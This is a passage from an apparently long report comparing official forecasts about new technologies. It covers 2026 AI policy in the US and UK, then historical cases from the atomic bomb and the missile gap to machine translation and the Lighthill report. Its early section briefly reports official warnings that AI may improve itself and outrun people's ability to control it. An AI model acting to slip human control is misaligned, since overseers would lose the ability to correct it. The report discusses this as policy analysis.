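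Little legislation followed before the elections. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson said the US would lose the race with China if it adopted emergency rules, while fellow Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Democrats disagreed over whether to ban superintelligence or settle for tougher safety reviews. A bipartisan bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, but neither it nor the other proposals seemed close to passing. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

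Procedure explains the contrast with the White House more than understanding does. Lutnick could restrict Fable with a letter, while a bill has to be drafted, go through committee and win a majority in both chambers. AI also falls under many committees, which rarely act together. Frost understood this in April, and his forecast about Congress has so far been more accurate than many forecasts about AI.

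### Britain's tipping point

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in the summer of 2026. He had said so little about AI that Naughton (2026), in *The six principles of AI*, wondered whether he had thought about it. By the end of July he had given the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" beyond which it could cause significant harm.

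Burnham was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. His information came from the government's AI Security Institute and from the industry. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he had spoken two days earlier to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The institute sent him a letter dated 29 November, and he asked it to publish the letter the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute as saying there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

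Researchers had said that for years. The newer evidence was about how much AI was contributing to its own development. OpenAI, for example, had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered October. Burnham was therefore reacting to evidence that was only weeks old, while American officials had taken much longer to react to the public signs of AI's hacking ability.

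He also described the uncertainty fairly. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told the MPs the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. His office was less careful when it wrote that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", because the heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress. Like other official statements about AI, the speech contained no date or probability.

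In Britain, an expert institute was only one of the likely influences on Burnham's thinking about AI. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The attack explains his urgent review of every department's defences, but it was not evidence that AI will soon build itself. The institute and the company chiefs more likely influenced his thinking on that subject. It helps that Britain funds the institute at roughly eight times the level of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year.

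Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and £500 million for testing models and for cyber defences. He also plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact" by November 2027. At the current pace, time horizons will have grown about tenfold by then.

### Too far, or in the wrong hands?

Sacks told Trump in May that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow American companies down, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Events have partly supported him, since the government forced two models off the market within weeks. But Lutnick did this under export control law, not the June order, so cancelling the order for good would not have prevented it.

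*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) supports the order but acknowledges its drawbacks. A company that waits for a review releases its model later than one that doesn't. The paper cites Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day review, the government might have had all six to examine at once, compared with about two under the 30-day limit. The government also gains the power to favour companies when it helps select the partners who get early access. Because the NSA's benchmark is secret, companies will find its decisions hard to challenge.

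Others fear political control more than delay. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, welcomed the administration's change of mind but took seriously the worry that officials might block models they consider "woke", or demand favours in return for approval. Anthropic's experience gives some grounds for this worry. Washington withdrew the company's models a few months after the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI had faced less scrutiny over a comparable model. But the government restored Anthropic's models in under three weeks, and it asked OpenAI to limit its next model too. Officials may have been acting on a grudge, or they may have been inexperienced and handled a real emergency badly.

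Published rules would make it easier to tell the two apart, so opposing the order was a strange way to guard against abuse. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote on 26 May that without settled rules, the White House would hastily improvise its response to the next threat, and 17 days later Anthropic received its 90 minutes' notice.

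## When have officials expected too little of a new technology?

It is too early to judge most official expectations about AI. For some older technologies the outcome is known, and historians can read papers that were once secret. Officials expected too little of the atomic bomb, the Soviet effort to copy it, Germany's long-range rocket and solar power. Each time, somebody had better evidence or a better argument while it still mattered. But these people were usually wrong about something else, which made it harder to recognise that they were right.

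### America's slow start on the atomic bomb

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered this splitting, called fission, in December 1938. By March 1939 the physicist George Pegram had arranged for Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, to brief the US Navy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the Navy expressed interest but only asked for further news.

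That autumn President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein about uranium and set up an advisory committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. Eleven days after its first meeting, the committee reported that an atomic bomb was a possibility. Progress then slowed. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 in early 1940, and a contract for $40,000 followed in November. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 for uranium projects, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

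Caution about the atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites Francis Perrin's estimate, published in Paris in May 1939, that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 tons with a casing that reflected neutrons back. No aircraft of the time could have carried that. Uranium-235 also makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is extremely laborious to separate. The physicist Niels Bohr said it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

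In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, lowered the estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb to a pound or two by considering nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. American scientists were still thinking about slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. But a slow-neutron bomb would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Ord found that the Americans overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them.

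In spring 1941 Briggs asked for an outside review, which Arthur Compton led for the National Academy of Sciences. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton recommended six months of intensified effort and then another review. He thought radioactive material might be ready to scatter over enemy territory in 1943 at the earliest, and that bombs were unlikely before 1945. Most of the work he proposed concerned a slow-neutron chain reaction in ordinary uranium. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, wanted to know whether uranium would be useful in a war that America might soon enter. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Compton's report and a second one that July disappointed Bush.

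Britain's MAUD Committee, which grew out of Frisch and Peierls's work, finished its own report the same month. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief" but now considered a bomb practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". They gave a method, a weight, a price and a date for the bomb. They also admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since uranium below the critical amount does not explode.

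| | American review, May 1941 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bomb | Hardly before 1945 | Material ready by the end of 1943 | August 1945 |
| Neutrons | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Uranium in the bomb | No figure | 25 lb (11 kg) | 64 kg |
| Explosive force | "Enormous" | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the uranium-235 plants | No figure | £5 million ($20 million) | At least $870 million |

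The British were right about the physics. They estimated that the explosion would yield about 160 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium, close to the roughly 200 at Hiroshima. But their predicted date was more than a year and a half too early, and they underestimated the cost of the plants more than fortyfold. The Americans' date was more accurate, but only because the government later changed course. According to Ord, it spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three.

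The British underestimate of the cost may even have helped the project. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium research for the rest of the war. Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes him as saying in September 1941 that he had changed his mind because he now saw plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon". He might have hesitated longer if he had known the true cost.

OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history from the US Department of Energy, shows that Bush, the official best placed to act, received a draft of the British findings in July by a route that bypassed Briggs, although Briggs is often blamed for the delay. Briggs did keep the findings from scientists who could have used them. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to America that summer to ask why nobody had replied to the MAUD Committee. According to the Nuclear Museum, he discovered that Briggs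 had put its reports in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. The president told him to move quickly on research but not to start production, and approved full-scale plants only in December 1942, according to Atomic Archive.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had pressed the government to act since 1939, blamed government secrecy. From autumn 1940, officials barred groups working on different parts of the problem from exchanging views freely. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) wrote that he and Fermi had made the measurements that pointed to a small bomb, but did not see what they meant because they had too little contact with Harold Urey, who was working on uranium separation at the same university. British physicists, who could talk to one another, did see it. Szilard was arguing his own case, and his forecasts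 were not always good either. In the same memo he gave the main separation plant and the plutonium reactors about an even chance of working, and both worked.

Szilard later thought the uranium committee had delayed the American bomb by a year, according to *The Manhattan Project* (2024), from the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century. Without that delay, the bomb might have been ready in August 1944, during the fighting in Europe and the Pacific, and nobody can know what Roosevelt would have done with it. Scientists were most afraid that the delay would allow Germany to get a bomb. Germany was little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), but American officials had no way of knowing in 1941 that it would make so little progress.

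### When would Stalin have the bomb?

The Soviet Union learned of the MAUD Committee's findings almost as soon as American scientists did. Ord writes that John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary in September 1941. After the war, American intelligence had to estimate when the Soviets would finish their own bomb.

Steury (2005), who worked as a historian at the CIA, describes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* how analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. In October 1946 they expected it between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted it could come before 1953 and were almost certain it could not come before 1951. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a July memo to President Truman, called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. Analysts repeated those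 dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested a bomb. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found another paper, produced three weeks after the test, that still gave mid-1953.

Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, was further off. War on the Rocks reports that he predicted the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb because he doubted that its industry could support the work.

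The CIA's analysts knew very little about the Soviet programme, so they estimated its progress from uranium supplies and American experience. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. They then added roughly the time America had needed to get from there to a bomb. This gave an "absolute lower limit" of January 1950, four months after the Soviets actually tested their first bomb.

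They had evidence that the Soviets were further along. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States produced a total of 3 to 5 tons a year, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium that pure. That summer another report from the works included shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow.

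The analysts calculated that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the other material suitable for a bomb. But they had estimated from pre-war geological surveys that Soviet uranium reserves were too small to supply such reactors. They trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly. But the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946 or earlier. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that its figure for the reserves had been too low. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make by 1955, but did not bring forward its predicted date for the first one.

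The intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army and Air Force all agreed with the 1948 memo, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme. British intelligence also based its forecast on a shortage of uranium, but the date it predicted, January 1951, was much closer. A covering note from the State Department in July 1949 described earlier figures as "educated guesses" and welcomed the first solid evidence, proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water for reactors. The officials thought their estimate was cautious. The note explained that military planners especially wanted to be on the safe side, so the estimate assumed that the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably quickly.

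They also believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, which would explain at most about half of the gap between August 1949 and mid-1953. Ord wrote his study to draw lessons for AI and other new technologies, and he expects spying on AI developers to work about as well. If rivals are only two months to two years behind, a leading developer can't postpone safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system. Ord also warns against treating the bomb as a close guide to AI, since AI is not a weapon and the world is not on the brink of total war.

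The first Soviet atomic test came about ten months before the earliest date that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had thought possible, and nearly four years before the date he had called most probable. He understated the error when he told Congress that it was only a few months and that he therefore did not think "we were taken by surprise".

Burr writes that the Soviet test helped prompt a proposal for massive American military spending, and that the bomb made Stalin bolder in supporting North Korea's invasion of the South. A correct forecast would not have stopped the Soviet bomb, but it would have given Washington more time to prepare. Some officials, including the atomic energy commissioner Lewis Strauss, had wanted a way to detect foreign tests whatever the forecasts said. By spring 1949 the Air Force was routinely flying aircraft with filters that caught radioactive dust,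 and one of them picked up traces of the explosion within days. The CIA office responsible for the estimates closed in 1950, and the failed forecast was the main reason people gave. The Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 surprised American officials again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Later in the decade, however, they overestimated Soviet missiles in what became known as the missile gap.

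### Lord Cherwell and the German rocket

In 1943 Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Winston Churchill's closest scientific adviser, refused to believe that Germany was building a long-range rocket. He was generally willing to believe in new weapons, and in August 1941 he had reported to Churchill on progress towards an atomic bomb.

The first hint had come in November 1939, when an anonymous German sent the British a report that mentioned rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The report covered so many secret projects that some officials doubted one man could know so much and suspected a hoax. By 1943 the British also had statements from agents and prisoners, and aerial photographs. Churchill's son-in-law Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, took charge of the investigation that April. Weapons and Warfare, a history site, describes Sandys as fairly certain that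 the rocket existed and R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, as undecided at first, though people often remember the dispute as one between Jones and Cherwell.

By 26 June, Jones had concluded in his report for Air Scientific Intelligence (1943) that the evidence could not have been planted and that the Germans had been developing a rocket for some time. He described it as about 38 feet long and weighing 40 to 80 tons. He thought that the Germans still had trouble controlling it in flight and that their engineers would prefer to wait until at least 1944, but that Hitler wanted to use it within months. He expected any bombardment of London to be light at first because few rockets probably existed yet. The only immediate remedy he could see was to bomb Peenemünde.

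Cherwell objected mainly that such a heavy rocket would need enormous thrust to leave the ground. At a meeting in the Cabinet War Room on 29 June, he ridiculed the whole idea. His argument had some force, given what the others were claiming. British planners had considered rockets that each carried ten tons of explosive, and estimated that one an hour for a month could kill 108,000 people in London. Phillips (2024) points out in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government* that the dispute was mainly about the weight of the warhead rather than the range.

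The V-2 weighed about 13 tons and carried roughly one ton of explosive. Jones's figure was at least three times too high, and Cherwell was right to doubt a rocket with a ten-ton warhead. But he wrongly concluded that there was no rocket at all. The Germans had built a smaller one, with an engine that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Two months later, Sandys was still guessing at the fuel. In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943), he supposed that it might be a new one with a very high energy content. He also judged a range of 200 miles "by no means impossible", which was about right.

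Cherwell's error did little harm because ministers did not wait for him to agree. British bombers attacked Peenemünde on 17 August, seven weeks after the meeting. In September 1944, the day after Sandys announced the defeat of the V-1, Germany's flying bomb, the first V-2 to hit London landed in Chiswick and killed three people. The government at first blamed the explosion on a gas main. The Germans launched more than 3,000 V-2s by the end of the war, according to an introduction to Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), and the British could not shoot them down.

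### Twenty years of low forecasts for solar power

The International Energy Agency advises governments on energy, and many rely on its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In 2000 the agency expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020, according to an article reposted by Energy Bulletin. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though panels reach their full output only in strong sun.) The world already had 178 gigawatts by the end of 2014, according to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016).

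The IEA's later outlooks also underestimated solar power. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's main scenario that year had annual installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035. The world installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, and the IEA expected nearly 600 for 2025, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Commercial forecasts were closer but also too low, as PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* shows.

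| Forecaster and year | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | 178 GW by 2014, over 700 GW by 2020 |
| SolarPower Europe, mid-2010s | About 500 GW in total by 2020 | Over 700 GW |
| IEA, 2018 | New installations falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | About 135 GW in 2020, nearly 600 GW expected for 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 125 GW a year through 2024 | About 135 GW in 2020 |

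Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, uses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra to explain how the IEA went wrong. Each new outlook updated the starting figure for annual solar installations but still projected that figure to stay roughly level. If the world installed 40 gigawatts one year, for example, the outlook would show about 40 for every year to come. If installations rose to 50 the next year, the new outlook would start at 50 and again stay flat. Hoekstra found the projections too low in every year since 2002, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*.

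In the IEA's defence, its main scenario works out what would follow from governments' existing and announced policies, and the agency does not call it a forecast. A journal study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine covered in April 2025, found the projections of energy demand largely accurate. But the agency also publishes medium-term reports that it does call forecasts, and it had to raise their renewables figures sharply too. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* compares the 2020 and 2022 forecasts.

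Extending the curve would not have given the right answer either. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year from 1983 to 2013, and that at that rate it would supply a fifth of the world's energy in 2027. The paper offered this only as an illustration, and solar power will fall far short of it. Still, it gave policymakers a better idea of the direction of change than a flat line did.

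A flat forecast may now be closer to the truth. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its solar forecast for the rest of the decade, citing slowdowns in China and the United States. Its 2025 outlook projects that the world will add an average of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is about the same as in 2025. The IEA's past forecasts were too low, which is a reason to check this one carefully but doesn't prove it wrong.

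The harm from the agency's errors is hard to estimate. A government that believed its forecasts would have had less reason to strengthen its grid for solar power or to plan for cheap electricity at midday. But governments also had other advice, and solar power spread quickly despite the forecasts.

### What kind of mistake was each?

Cherwell and the American uranium scientists misjudged what was physically possible. One calculation can overturn such a belief, as when Frisch and Peierls cut the estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb from tons to pounds. Letting people compare notes helps, as does asking a doubter exactly which version of the device is impossible. Cherwell's objection ruled out an 80-ton rocket but not a 13-ton one. Even a correct answer about the physics doesn't settle how much a device will cost or when it will be ready, and the MAUD Committee got both wrong.

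The CIA's analysts knew that an atomic bomb was possible because their own country had built one, but they misjudged how fast the Soviet Union was moving. They needed evidence from inside the Soviet programme more than they needed better physics. When they got that evidence, in the calcium reports from Bitterfeld, they gave more weight to old geological surveys. They could have worked out how large the uranium reserves would have to be if the reports were true, and then looked for the missing ore.

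In the IEA's case, everyone knew that solar panels worked, and the installation figures were public, but the agency underestimated how fast the panels would spread. This mistake lasted the longest of those described here, though it was also the easiest to detect, because the agency could have compared its old projections with the results in an afternoon.

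## When have officials expected too much of a new technology?

American intelligence agencies predicted that the first Soviet atomic bomb would come later than it did, and ten years later they greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviets would have. Officials have also expected too much of nuclear power, driverless cars and, more than once, AI. When AI disappointed them, two governments cut research on it after reading reports that were mostly right about the machines of their day.

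### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history released in 2011, compares the official estimates of early 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets really had.

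| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and earlier projections had been even higher. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force projected 500.

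The agencies had little evidence because Soviet secrecy kept them away from the factories and bases. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. They also tracked test flights of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, and reasonably assumed that the Soviets meant to deploy a missile they kept testing.

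To estimate how many missiles the Soviets would build, the agencies asked what they would want them for. In the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the estimate behind the table, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles ready to fire in mid-1961 could severely damage America's bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme that such a large force would have required, so they settled on 140 to 200, which matched what one or two factories could produce. They did not know that the SS-6 was a poor weapon. It was huge, it needed elaborate launch sites, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

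The Air Force argued that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would have 880 launchers by mid-1964. The Army and Navy preferred the low end of the joint estimate. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, point out that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, which ran America's long-range bombers and missiles and so was the service most likely to benefit from a large threat. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and even their figure for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. Self-interest therefore explains why the services disagreed better than it explains why all their estimates were too high.

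There was already evidence against the estimates. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could not conclusively identify one operational missile outside the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a programme of the expected size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find them. The Air Force replied that the missiles must be in areas that American U-2 spy planes had not photographed. This was hard to disprove. It became harder after 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph two of the suspected bases, and flights over the Soviet Union stopped.

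Satellites settled the argument. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, according to Bird and Bird. The pictures were less sharp, but they covered enough ground to show where there were no missiles. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, said that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the United States Intelligence Board's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. It also predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and the Soviets turned out to have 91. The Air Force dissented and expected about 250.

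By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the supposed gap in the 1960 election, and it may have helped him win. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that the head of the CIA briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July, yet in October Kennedy was still saying on television that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s. His claim had a basis, since every official estimate showed a large Soviet force. The estimates were also confusing, because until January 1960 officials had told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build, and then they switched to how many the Soviets probably would build. The figures fell, and senators suspected the administration of changing the measure to hide the danger.

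A CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argues that the intelligence agencies' estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. It blames the impression made by Soviet successes in space and missile tests. That view is convenient for the CIA, but Sputnik would certainly have frightened people even without secret estimates.

The United States started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear weapons programmes after 1957. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. The Kennedy administration decided to build a thousand of one type alone, the Minuteman, even though it knew by autumn 1961 that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet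 plans.

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* reports that in the 1960s analysts underestimated the number of Soviet launchers by about as many as they had previously overestimated it, though the error was a much smaller share of a much larger force. It attributes the underestimate to analysts not seeing how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. Analysts who remembered the missile gap may also have been wary of raising another alarm. The earlier overestimate had helped to enlarge the American force that the Soviets were catching up with.

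### A thousand reactors by 2000

American forecasts of nuclear power were at first too low and later too high. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, repeatedly had to raise its projections in the 1960s, as Resources' *Atomic power plants* noted at the time. Electricity companies announced plans for 30 new plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, and they ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973.

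The commission published *Nuclear power 1973-2000* in December 1972. It expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or roughly 800 to 1,500 large reactors. In 2000 the country had just over 100 reactors, with a combined capacity of slightly less than 100 gigawatts. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2007* counts only 132 full-power licences in the half-century from 1957, including those for reactors that later closed.

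The forecast relied on the surge in orders and on electricity use, which had been doubling about every ten years, but both were poor guides. The manufacturers had sold many early plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, so the first orders reflected demand at prices below cost. In 1967 Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest American electricity companies, had compared the rush to a bandwagon. Orders were also easy to cancel. At the end of 1974, 233 American reactors were operating, under construction or on order, and a large share of the unfinished ones were never completed. Even if companies had finished all 233, reaching the commission's lowest figure would have required about 600 more.

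After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity use grew much more slowly, and nuclear plants took longer to build and cost more than planned. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* describes high costs, court fights and cancellations, and says companies abandoned plants in Indiana, Ohio, Texas and Washington state within a year. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* also cites public protest and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but argues that the American industry never solved its own technical and economic problems.

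Yet by 1985 France got about half its electricity from reactors, mostly of an American design, because the state electricity company ordered many near-identical plants with the government's backing. The American forecasters were right about what a reactor could do, but they overestimated how many would be built in a country with dozens of separate electricity companies, rising interest rates and active courts.

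The mistake also affected research. Hundreds of reactors would have used up the cheap uranium, so the commission gave top priority to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes. A hundred reactors left plenty of uranium, and in 1983 Congress cancelled the breeder the government had planned to build in Tennessee.

### Driverless cars by 2021

In November 2017 Philip Hammond, Britain's finance minister, announced £75 million for AI and a change in the rules for driverless cars. His office estimated that Britain's driverless car industry would be worth £28 billion by 2035, according to *UK budget aims for driverless cars by 2021* (2017). The Budget paper said the government wanted "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021".

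That was a fairly loose aim, not a forecast. Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017* (2017), a law firm's summary, took it to mean that companies would be able to test cars without a safety operator by then. The rules at the time required a trained person to supervise the car and be ready to take over, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK government wants to see fully driverless cars on UK roads* explains. A minister could therefore have met the target with a single test of an empty car on a quiet road, although newspaper readers would have expected driverless cars to be on sale.

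The Conversation's *UK's driverless cars stuck on testing roundabout* (2017) objected that Silicon Valley was leading and that no public evidence showed Britain was ahead. The objection has held up well. In 2021 no driverless service was carrying the British public. Parliament passed the necessary law only in 2024, and ministers then planned small commercial trials from spring 2026 and full rules for the second half of 2027.

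Driverless taxis are now common in some American cities, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. But cars that can handle nearly every street still have trouble with unusual situations, which is largely why the technology took longer than its early demonstrations suggested.

Britain's missed target cost little. The government would have needed to change the law eventually, and it did not commit large sums to a particular design. The mistake would have been more expensive for a council that stopped planning bus routes in 2017 because it expected driverless taxis within four years.

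### "None is in immediate prospect"

Machine translation was the first AI technology to disappoint governments. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words. One of the project's leaders suggested that translation by computer might be practical in important fields within three to five years. The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted Russian documents translated for their own use or for scientists, and they paid for research for about a decade.

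In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to examine what the agencies were getting for their money. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared computers with human translators on quality, speed and cost, and concluded that the country wasn't short of translators. It found human translation cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers, according to Pangeanic's *ALPAC report*, presumably because a bad translation wastes every reader's time.

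ALPAC defined machine translation as turning a foreign text into a useful English one without any human translation or editing. By that standard, it wrote, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". It was right, since the systems of 1966 produced rough drafts that people had to correct. The committee admitted that it could not judge how difficult or expensive those corrections were.

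Many readers overlooked the word "immediate". Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee's work might give mechanical translation, then a field about twelve years old, "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". In the history *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) says that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. Researchers were almost ashamed to admit an interest in the subject. Some American projects continued, according to Pangeanic.

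Anyone with a phone can now get a usable translation of a scientific article in seconds. The programs that do this were trained on enormous collections of text that nobody had in digital form in 1966, and they run on computers that nobody could have built then. More money in the 1970s would probably not have brought them much sooner. But ALPAC's evidence concerned the price and quality of existing systems, so it could not have shown how well later methods would work.

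### Lighthill's two months

Britain had a similar experience seven years later. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had to decide which AI projects to support. The AI pioneer John McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the head of the council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on the motion of fluids, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, then described the field as it looked to an outsider. The council published his survey with comments from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

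Lighthill approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He thought attempts to build general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect those two kinds of work, had achieved very little. His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that can make ten moves at each step has to search a hundred sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten. Programs that did well on small puzzles therefore failed on realistic problems.

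Lighthill was right about the programs of 1973, and right to doubt the scientists who had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and were working on it, and that the study of intelligence was a subject in its own right, whether or not it helped with robots or brains. He also complained that Lighthill mentioned many authors but no specific papers. Lighthill had spent only two months on a field that takes longer to master, but as an outsider he did not depend on its grants.

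The council cut its support, and for years serious AI research continued at only a few British universities. Those who read the survey as a verdict on AI in general treated the explosion as a permanent barrier. But the explosion only affects programs that examine every possibility, which people don't do and programs no longer have to. The system that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 had learned from examples which few moves were worth examining. Lighthill could hardly have foreseen this, but McCarthy, in his review, had treated the explosion as a problem that research might solve.

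### Japan's fifth generation

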